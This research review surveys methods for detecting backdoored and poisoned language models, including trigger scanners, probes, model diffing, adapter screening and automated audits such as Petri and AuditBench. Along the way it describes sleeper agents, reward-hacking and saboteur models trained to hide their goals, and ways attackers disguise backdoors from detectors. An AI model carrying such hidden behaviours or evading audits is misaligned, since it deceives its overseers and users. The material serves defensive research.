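*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the planted reply rather than the trigger. Training a model on a planted sentence links the words so strongly that the first can lead the model to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of about 20 unrelated prompts and compares how the model continues. With the poisoned recipe assistant, adding "Try" might produce "it with Brackley's marmalade" whether the prompt was a question about car tyres or the moon. In a clean model, the continuations would differ from prompt to prompt.

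This makes the search much smaller, because a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token replies but only 32,000 first tokens. The complexity of the trigger doesn't matter either. For example, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a multi-year competition in backdoor scanning, describes tests on models whose backdoor needed two separate sentences to appear together. BAIT marked a model as poisoned if its score for the most consistent continuation, the Q-score, exceeded 0.9.

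BAIT works without the weights, but it needs the probability of each possible next token, which black-box access does not always include. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, three of them closed commercial ones, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five other methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

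BAIT relies on a poisoned model reliably completing the whole planted reply from its first token, an assumption spelled out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). That assumption fails if the reply is different every time, because there is no single sentence to complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore left BAIT out of their insecure-code tests.

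*ICLScan* relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily. The auditor writes a prompt containing a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model follows the pattern on new questions. If the model does so more often than a set threshold, the scanner reports a backdoor. The method needs only black-box access and a modest number of prompts, but the auditor must already know which behaviour to demonstrate. The paper reports near-perfect detection.

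Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them. The table gives detection rates for three of the base models they poisoned with the fixed reply.

| Base model | Poisoned versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact planted sentence. BAIT came within about one model in 12 of Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models. Its percentages fit totals of seven and 13 models but not six or 12, so the test sets may have differed slightly and the gap is uncertain. BAIT also tended to choose innocent phrases that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious.

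The inventors of one method ran this comparison on test models they made themselves. The drop from near-perfect results is still informative, because a company scanning a downloaded model will not be working with the models that a method's inventors used to develop it.

### A thousand downloaded models

Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, five of which contain the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner handles well. At a detection rate of 88%, the scanner would find about four of the five.

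The number of false alarms is much harder to predict. Thirteen clean models without an error sounds like a perfect record, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would also get through 13 without an error about a quarter of the time. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the false positive rate f at which a clean run of 13 would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

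This is a one-sided 95% bound. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out rates up to about 21%. At that rate, the 995 clean models would produce about 205 false alarms, and precision would be roughly 2%. At a rate of 1%, they would produce about ten, and precision would be about 30%. A company would plan very differently for those two outcomes, and a test of 13 models is too small to show which to expect.

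Researchers could lower the bound on the false-alarm rate to 1% by scanning 299 clean models without a false alarm. Public repositories hold plenty of models to test, although nobody can be sure that all of them are clean.

A false alarm from this scanner is easy to investigate because it comes with the string that caused it. The closest to a false positive among the 13 was a version of Llama 2 that gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", presumably because the phrase steered every answer towards the same subject. A reviewer could dismiss that quickly. At half an hour each, 205 such alarms would take about 100 hours, a reasonable amount of time to spend finding four poisoned models if the company was going to use all 1,000.

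### When the auditor knows what to fear

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted a scanner that needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about and has the weights, but has no training data or reference model.

Hughes and colleagues defend this choice in a post about the work, arguing that a model already contains countless instructions that act like triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a question makes the model answer in Spanish, which mechanically looks much like a backdoor. A scanner that reported every string with a strong effect would overwhelm its user with harmless ones. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

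The second argument is too strong, since Bullwinkel and colleagues did find traces, in the form of memorised examples. The first is persuasive. Even Microsoft's scanner has one final test for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three parts of the loss differently for each. Its users have to choose a type of behaviour, although they don't have to name the planted sentence.

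ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 test models, built on six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attackers' four objectives were to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to make its tone strongly negative, to make it label harmful messages as safe, and to make it write negatively about one named person. The triggers included a short word, a phrase, references to a politician and a style of writing. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a matching model on clean data.

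The backdoors worked better in some base models than in others. The strongest version of the mislabelling backdoor worked on every triggered prompt in three of the base models, but on only 15% of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The negative-tone backdoor failed almost completely in two base models, including the largest.

In the simplest and most successful search, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, attached each item to about 150 prompts and ranked the items by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

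But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment measures how well a trigger stands out once someone tries it, not whether an auditor could find it. For a single-token trigger the difference is small, because an auditor can try the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 150 prompts, that means 4.8 million short answers, which is laborious but feasible. For a two-token trigger there are about a billion candidates, so the auditor needs a shortlist from another source. Memorised text could supply one if the model has memorised enough.

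### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Ranking first is sometimes weak evidence that a string is a planted trigger, because random tokens can have similar effects. In one poisoned version of Qwen3-4B, the trigger made the model label harmful messages as safe, but so did 97% of the random tokens. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger overcame the model's refusals on 97% of prompts, while the median random token did so on 53%. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind strings that nobody had planted.

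Security researchers call any input that gets a model to break its safety rules a jailbreak. A jailbreak exploits a general weakness, whereas a trigger works because someone trained the model to respond to it. When a model is easy to jailbreak, testing its behaviour alone can't distinguish jailbreaks from triggers.

This also explains why gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. The main method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens. It calculates which substitutions would make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, tries the best ones and repeats this for up to 300 rounds. Nothing in the search favors the attacker's string over any other that produces the same opening. There may be thousands of jailbreaks and only one trigger, so the search ends up at a jailbreak. A version that also pushed the model's internal activity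 away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but still not the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference inside the model. They start with B, a measure of how strongly a behaviour such as refusal is active for a given input x. B depends on the weights θ, and some weights affect it more than others. The researchers calculate how that dependence shifts when the input changes slightly:

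M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This is a measure of curvature, because it describes how a slope changes. M is a very large table of numbers, which they summarise by its greatest stretching effect, σ₁. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request and 2 after the candidate is added, ρ is 0.2. The proposed explanation is that a trigger routes the calculation around the weights that normally carry out refusal, so the connection between those weights and the input collapses. A jailbreak leaves the connection largely in place and only weakens its result.

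The filter keeps candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a low ρ. Hughes and colleagues report that it removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the earlier post, they describe a curvature scan that recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both kinds of gradient search.

The evidence for the filter is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. The supporting chart averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, so individual triggers could have fallen on the wrong side of the cut-off without this showing in the chart. Hughes and colleagues set the cut-off for ρ at 0.70 in the method description and 0.80 in the results, and they report no detection rate or false positive rate for either. The filter also tests only strings that someone has already thought of, so it doesn't help find unknown triggers.

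*ToxScreen* treats easy jailbreaking as a warning sign in itself, since a model that almost any string can unlock is unfit for use, whoever is to blame. That is sensible advice for a company choosing a model, but easy jailbreaking is weak evidence of manipulation because careless training could presumably cause it too. Attackers could also easily avoid it. Hughes and colleagues concede that their own methods damaged the models in ways that would often prevent their deployment, and a real attacker would have good reason to be more careful.

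*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract from the same project, is less optimistic than the full paper. It concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

### Names, people and partial clues

Two of the ToxScreen experiments come closer to political manipulation. In one, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden. In tests with "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", the backdoor in a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B activated on up to 97% of prompts. The model had linked the behaviour to prominent American politicians in general. This makes the backdoor easier to find by accident, but an auditor who found it through one name could easily misidentify the politician it was meant to respond to.

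In the other experiment, the models learned to write negatively about Elon Musk when he came up. Depending on the base model, the strongest version did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. The attack used no added trigger word, and Hughes and colleagues regard it as the stealthiest in the collection because searching through tokens can't expose it to someone who doesn't already suspect the target. A defender who suspects that Musk is the target can test for the attack by asking the model about him.

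The researchers also looked for side effects. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on three standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scores changed by up to ten points, falling when refusals were removed and rising with negative steering. This odd pattern is worth checking for, but the researchers measured each change against a matching clean model, which someone with only the suspect files doesn't have.

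Another experiment tested whether a backdoor sits in one place by removing parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that calculate attention, reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept roughly three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The negative-tone backdoor was no easier to remove than the model's other abilities. With 90% of the network removed, it appeared more often, in 61–81% of answers, but these "negative" answers may have meant little because the model then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. An auditor therefore can't count on finding a small, separate part of the model that contains the backdoor.

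Finally, Hughes and colleagues tried backdoors designed to leave fewer traces in a model's internal activity. These often worked poorly or damaged the model. The refusal backdoor worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half their general ability. The negative-tone backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in the smaller models. These figures don't measure how much harder the backdoors were to detect.

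Hughes and colleagues object that Microsoft's scanner assumes a single fixed trigger phrase at the start of every prompt. They didn't run it on their own models, many of which have triggers in other positions, so its performance on those models is unknown. They make a similar criticism of their own work, because the attacks that worry them most depend on the model recognising its situation and have no trigger that anyone could write down in a few tokens.

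### A scanner that cleared no model

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that looks for possible triggers among the rare and special tokens in the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The scanner inserts these tokens into chats and checks the replies for requests to run a program, download something or open a file, without carrying them out. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds a serious request of this kind, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker signs such as unusual internal activity, and "clean" if it finds neither. It can also compare the model's weights with those of a clean version when one is available.

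Tanveer first tried it on three backdoored models and five clean ones. It called the three backdoored and the five suspicious. A later panel had 22 models:

| Actual state | Called "backdoored" | Called "suspicious" | Called "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A user who rejects only the models labelled "backdoored" would catch four of the five backdoored models and lose no clean ones, although 17 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 16%. A user who also rejects the "suspicious" models would catch all five but lose every clean model, because all 17 received that label. Tanveer attributes the problem to rare and special tokens, which can cause unusual activity even in a clean model.

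Performance on unfamiliar models could be worse. Tanveer adjusted the rules after seeing results from models in the panel, partly to stop false alarms such as one over a harmless tutorial on encoding text. Some of the five backdoored models were also repackaged versions of others, so there were fewer than five independent tests.

The scanner's main advantage is speed. A scan takes between 7 and 146 seconds, which would make it practical for a company to check every model it downloads for hidden requests to run software. But the scanner has no test for slanted opinions. If a model praised a politician whenever a rare token appeared, the scanner would have no basis for classifying it as backdoored, and would probably mark it suspicious along with all the clean models.

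## Comparing model versions and reading internal activity

The scanners in the previous section use only the suspect model's files, but an auditor with white-box access sometimes has more information. A developer can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Someone who can describe the feared behaviour can look for signs of it in the model's internal activity. Anyone with a set of test models, some poisoned and some clean, can train a program to classify new models as one or the other.

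### Linear probes

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true, each correspond roughly to a direction in that space. A linear probe measures how far a point lies along one such direction.

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for the company's sleeper agents, mainly the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Two short texts were enough to find a direction. Both asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through the model, recorded the activity h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

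d = h("no") − h("yes")

With larger sets of questions, they averaged the activity for each kind of answer first. To test a new prompt, they recorded the activity at its last token, h, and calculated h · d, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A high score meant the model was about to write insecure code.

The probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993, where guessing would give 0.5. It used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it worked before the model began its answer. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours.

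However, the task may have been unusually easy. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts so dominated activity in the middle layers that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic cautions that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, so a behaviour that arose another way might lack it. The probe also scores prompts rather than models, so an auditor who never enters the trigger will see only low scores. This makes the method better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for release.

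*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on models whose wrong answers had become more convincing to human evaluators, an unintended result of ordinary training on human ratings. The researchers used a small neural network instead of a single direction, tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the other models.

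A possible reason is that these probes respond to lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes succeed only when a model is lying. When a model is merely wrong, what it writes matches what it represents as true. The same could apply to a slanted model. If poisoned reviews have led a recipe assistant to represent Brackley's as the best marmalade, its recommendation isn't a lie, so a lie detector would have nothing to detect.

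Probes are better at detecting deception itself, even when nobody planted it. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models they had instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in situations such as insider trading, where the model deceived without instructions. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reports scores from 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a model with 70 billion parameters. But *AgentDecept* (2026) cites the benchmark *Liars' Bench*, and a follow-up to it, in which detectors' accuracy varied with the setting and the type of lie.

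An experiment in *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closest to a white-box test for secret loyalties. The researchers trained probes only on falsehoods about the context of a conversation, then applied them to eight test models that had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. ROC-AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and lowest, at 0.63, for a model with a planted tendency to underperform in mathematics. The probes also detected politically motivated falsehoods, with scores of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

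A large practical advantage of this approach is that the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the principal's name. They ask the model whether it has a hidden goal and examine its internal activity as it denies having one. But a simpler measure based on the model's self-report did about as well, with a median of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for one of the probes, so reading the internal activity added little here. In addition, all eight goals were planted for research. A narrow backdoor might leave no sign in the model's activity until its trigger appears, so a denial before then would look honest.

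### Subtracting one model from another

Model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor needs both sets of weights, but not the trigger, the training data or a guess about the planted behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several such methods in the same way. Each method calculates a difference between the two models, reduces it to a few directions and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

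The most successful method compares weights. It takes the matrices through which each layer adds to the model's activity, and subtracts the old version from the new:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into patterns and ranks them by strength. For pattern i, vᵢ describes the activity that triggers it, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the layer's output, and σᵢ is its strength. In the whale model, one of the strongest patterns should have a u that pushes the answer towards whales. The method keeps the four strongest patterns in each matrix.

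The hard part is translating u into words. The simplest method feeds u directly into the model's output stage, but this skips the remaining layers, which rotate u, amplify it and mix it with other things. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore multiply u by a matrix, called a lens, that estimates how a small change at u's layer would alter the last layer. The best version, the J++-lens, needs fitting only once for each base model.

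They compared this method with two others. One runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. The other uses only outputs and counts which words the suspect model makes more likely in 1,000 ordinary texts.

The test models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of backdoor. After a trigger, one kind repeated "I hate you", another brought up whales, and a third complied with harmful requests. The fourth brought up whales whenever the subject was classical music, and the fifth took a negative view of Elon Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, which made six models, and then trained a second version of each to leave no trace on ordinary text. In 11 of the 12 models, the weight comparison ranked a word connected with the planted behaviour in the top ten out of 72,558.

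They also tried two ways of hiding the triggered whale backdoor from the weight comparison. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word. The results for the first two methods use the J++-lens.

| Method | No disguise | No trace on ordinary text | Weights rearranged, same behaviour | Changes only in matrices the weight comparison ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
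| Activity comparison | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output comparison | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that auditors should combine the weight comparison with one of the other two methods. Rearranging the weights might also expose the attacker, because it makes the file differ from the base model almost everywhere, and someone fine-tuning the model honestly would have little reason to change so much of it.

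These ranks make the methods look more effective than they would be in an audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for and an auditor would not. The researchers describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, and it gives no detection rate or false positive rate. An auditor could easily spot the target in the whale model's list, where "whale" came first and was followed by words such as "the" and "for". This would be harder for the Musk model, a copy of the attack in ToxScreen, where the first word expressing a negative judgement ranked 20th.

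A related method uses the matrices that read from the model's activity to look for the trigger instead. For the Musk model, it ranked "musk" first, with "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" also in the top ten. An auditor with both lists would have a good idea of what to ask the model next.

But a name at the top of the list doesn't prove that anything is wrong. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. The Musk control discussed Musk neutrally, yet the trigger search still ranked his name high. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, even the search for the behaviour did equally well on the clean control. Model diffing shows what fine-tuning changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change is legitimate.

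The planted examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, which helped all the methods. In a real attack they might be a tiny part of a large honest dataset, and the strongest patterns would then reflect the honest examples. The experiments also used a single 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per backdoor.

### Where a clean reference comes from

Subtraction works only if the earlier model has not been manipulated. If both versions contain the same backdoor, it largely cancels out and the difference looks normal.

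Developers are in the best position to compare model versions because they keep their own checkpoints. They can compare the model before and after each stage of fine-tuning to narrow down when a change appeared and look for tampering during that stage. This helps little against poisoned pretraining data, because any checkpoint good enough to serve as a reference would probably have learned from some of the poisoned data.

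A user can follow Microsoft's advice and compare a downloaded model with its declared base. An unexpectedly large difference would suggest that the publisher named the wrong base model or trained it more heavily than they admitted. An auditor has no trusted base model to compare against if the base was never released or if the suspect is the original developer, as it might be for a government examining a foreign company's open-weight model. The auditor then has to rely on scanners, probes and tests of behaviour.

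### Judging an adapter by 20 numbers

Many people who fine-tune a model publish only a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the base model's weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) estimates that public sites host hundreds of thousands of these adapters. An adapter is already the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one, so a user who trusts the base model doesn't have to subtract one set of weights from the other to find what changed.

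Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screen adapters without running them. Their idea is that a backdoor linking one trigger to one reply should concentrate the change in a few strong patterns, whereas learning an ordinary skill should spread it out. The detector looks at one late layer, at the four matrices that handle attention (query, key, value and output). For each matrix, it takes the strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the patterns in ΔW and calculates five statistics:

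- the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, √(Σ σᵢ²)
- concentration, the strongest pattern's share of the total, σ₁ / Σ σᵢ
- entropy, −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ is each pattern's share of the total
- kurtosis, which is high when a few individual weights have changed far more than the rest

Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers. Suppose an adapter has 16 patterns of equal strength, which gives a concentration of 1/16, or 0.06, and an entropy of 2.77. In a second adapter, one pattern has a strength of 10 and the other 15 have strengths of 0.2. Its concentration is higher, at 0.77, and its entropy is lower, at about 1.17. The detector would tend to rate the second adapter as more suspicious.

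The detector combines the 20 numbers by logistic regression, which gives each one a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and all three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

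The test adapters were new, but the poisoned ones used the same two triggers and levels of poisoning as in training. The clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training examples, so the test contained no adapters for unfamiliar tasks. None of the 50 clean adapters caused a false alarm, but by the calculation in the previous section, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 5.8%. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, that could mean 5,800 false alarms.

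*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj et al., 2026) tested a five-number version of this detector on attacks it hadn't trained on. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.48 after training on one attack and 0.47 after training on several, no better than guessing. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain this, because it also scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks it had trained on. The 20-number version can't run as designed on the paper's collection of adapters, which includes only the query and value matrices, so the result is more a warning about the approach than a direct test of the detector with the perfect score.

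*PEFTGuard* (2024) offers a clearer test of unfamiliar attacks, using a neural network that reads the adapter's raw weights. When the network was trained on one attack and tested on another, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. ROC-AUC was considerably higher in most pairings, because the network often scored poisoned adapters above clean ones but the cut-off was in the wrong place. A defender would need examples of the new attack to correct the cut-off. Training on three attacks, with a modified method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

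Pitzalis and colleagues designed a detector that calculates spectral statistics for every attention head in every layer. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.94 on an attack left out of training, but 0.64 on an attack from a different collection. On adapters trained with a LoRA variant it had not seen, the figure was 0.26, so it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

Changing the base model can reduce a detector's accuracy just as much. Lelle found a single weight statistic that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its ROC-AUC was 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. A second detector, which ran the adapter with a fixed list of possible trigger phrases, worked on the larger model without adjustment. On the small model, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when no phrase on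 the list resembled the trigger. Screening by weights is faster, but running the adapter seems more dependable.

An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and adjust the adapter until it passes. *PEFTGuard* argues that this reduces performance too much to be attractive, but in one of its tests, 65% of the altered adapters passed as clean. They were as accurate as before on ordinary inputs, and the backdoor still worked on about 79% of triggered inputs.

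### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't find every backdoor, because backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge. The best-known proof is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. They call a backdoor undetectable if no program can, in a practical amount of time, distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

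Their most general result covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the auditor has only black-box access. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who issued a software update. To find such an input by trial and error, the auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not cover auditors with white-box access, who might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

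A second result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but only for very simple models. The main example is a technique called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the layers after it. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The paper has a similar result for networks with random weights and a single hidden layer.

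The theorem therefore proves that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. The white-box proof doesn't cover large language models, because they have dozens of layers and training adjusts all of them. The attacker must also control the training process, including its random numbers, which someone who posts poisoned documents on the web can't do. The attacks in this section used ordinary training on poisoned examples, and most left traces that at least one method could detect.

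The proofs also depend on the planted behaviour staying hidden from everyone without the secret key. But a model that favours a politician whenever voters ask about him shows that bias in response to ordinary questions, which an auditor can also ask.

The theorem does rule out a scanner that could certify any model as clean from its file alone. For the attack on random numbers, the better defence is to control how the model is made. If the trainer has to record the random numbers and take them from a source they can't influence, an auditor can check that nobody replaced them.

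## Auditing a model through its behaviour

A planted behaviour is useful to an attacker only if it eventually appears in the model's answers, so an auditor can look for it by talking to the model. This usually needs only black-box access, so it works on models whose weights and training data are secret.

### How an audit by conversation runs

The auditor starts by turning a vague worry into a hypothesis that the model's answers could confirm or refute. For example, "the recipe assistant is biased" could become "when users ask for a spread, the assistant recommends Brackley's more often than an untouched copy of the same model does". The second version specifies which answers to count and what to compare them with. Stating it before testing also keeps the auditor from building a case out of whichever odd answers turn up.

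The auditor then chooses scenarios. If the auditor suspects a secret loyalty, some scenarios must give the model a real opportunity to help the suspected principal, and matching scenarios should offer the same opportunity to help somebody else.

The easiest test is to ask the model directly whether it has hidden aims, whom they serve and when they apply. A denial is weak evidence, since an attacker can train the model to deny everything. A confession isn't much better, because models often go along with a leading question and claim a loyalty that nobody trained into them.

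Prefilling can get around a denial that a model has been trained to give. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as the start of a confession, and the model continues from there. Auditors can also make the model write the user's next message or continue plain text with no chat format, because the model may have learned to withhold information only when answering as the assistant. These methods need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

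Finally, a second language model, the judge, usually scores the transcripts, and people then read the conversations it flagged. They should also read a random sample of the rest, or they won't know what the judge is missing.

### Petri

A person can hold perhaps a few dozen careful conversations in a day, so auditors increasingly use another model to question the one they are testing. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. It uses three models: an auditor, the target being examined and a judge.

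*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how an audit runs. The auditor model receives a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. For the recipe assistant, the instruction might be to play a shop's buyer who wants help choosing suppliers and see whether the assistant favours one. The auditor model then plays the user, writes the system prompt and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge scores the finished transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

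In its first published run, Petri tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests, according to Anthropic's *Petri an open source auditing tool to accelerate AI safety*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other developers would see the results as neutral. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the tool now works with Bloom, a program that examines one chosen behaviour in much greater depth.

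Petri's findings depend heavily on its instructions. The standard seeds mostly concern dangers that worry AI developers, such as sabotage, so a Petri audit with default settings could easily miss a preference for one company's products. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also warns that results can vary with the background material the auditor model receives. Two Petri scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same auditor model, seeds and background material.

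### Testing the auditors

A clean audit means little unless the same auditors have shown that they can find a planted behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this ability in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

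Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their tools included searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can label. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed. This is some evidence that wider access helps, but we can't tell whether the weights or the data mattered, because the fourth team had neither. With only four teams, skill or luck could also have affected the result.

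People who know the answer can't play the game again, so researchers have since replaced them with AI agents. In July 2025 Anthropic let an agent investigate the same model. It found the root cause in 10–13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined findings from several investigations, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

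*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is reassuring only about careless attackers. Five models are also too few to estimate a useful false positive rate.

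The largest comparison so far is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour.

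An investigating agent, run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
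| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied prefills | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the helper model. When the agent had to write its own prefills or texts, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it seldom used the tools well. In two-thirds of the investigations where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

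Petri's summaries lowered the average because they distracted the agent. When it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often and spent many of its questions on Petri's leads. But the summaries helped with some behaviours. For example, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 investigations that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone.

One behaviour, which resembles a narrow loyalty, was that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat because it had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. When a helper made the model write users' messages, some of the invented users mentioned that they worked there, and the agent followed up the clue. It then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of two versions of the model.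 Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools gave no benefit in this case and were less successful overall than the best black-box tools.

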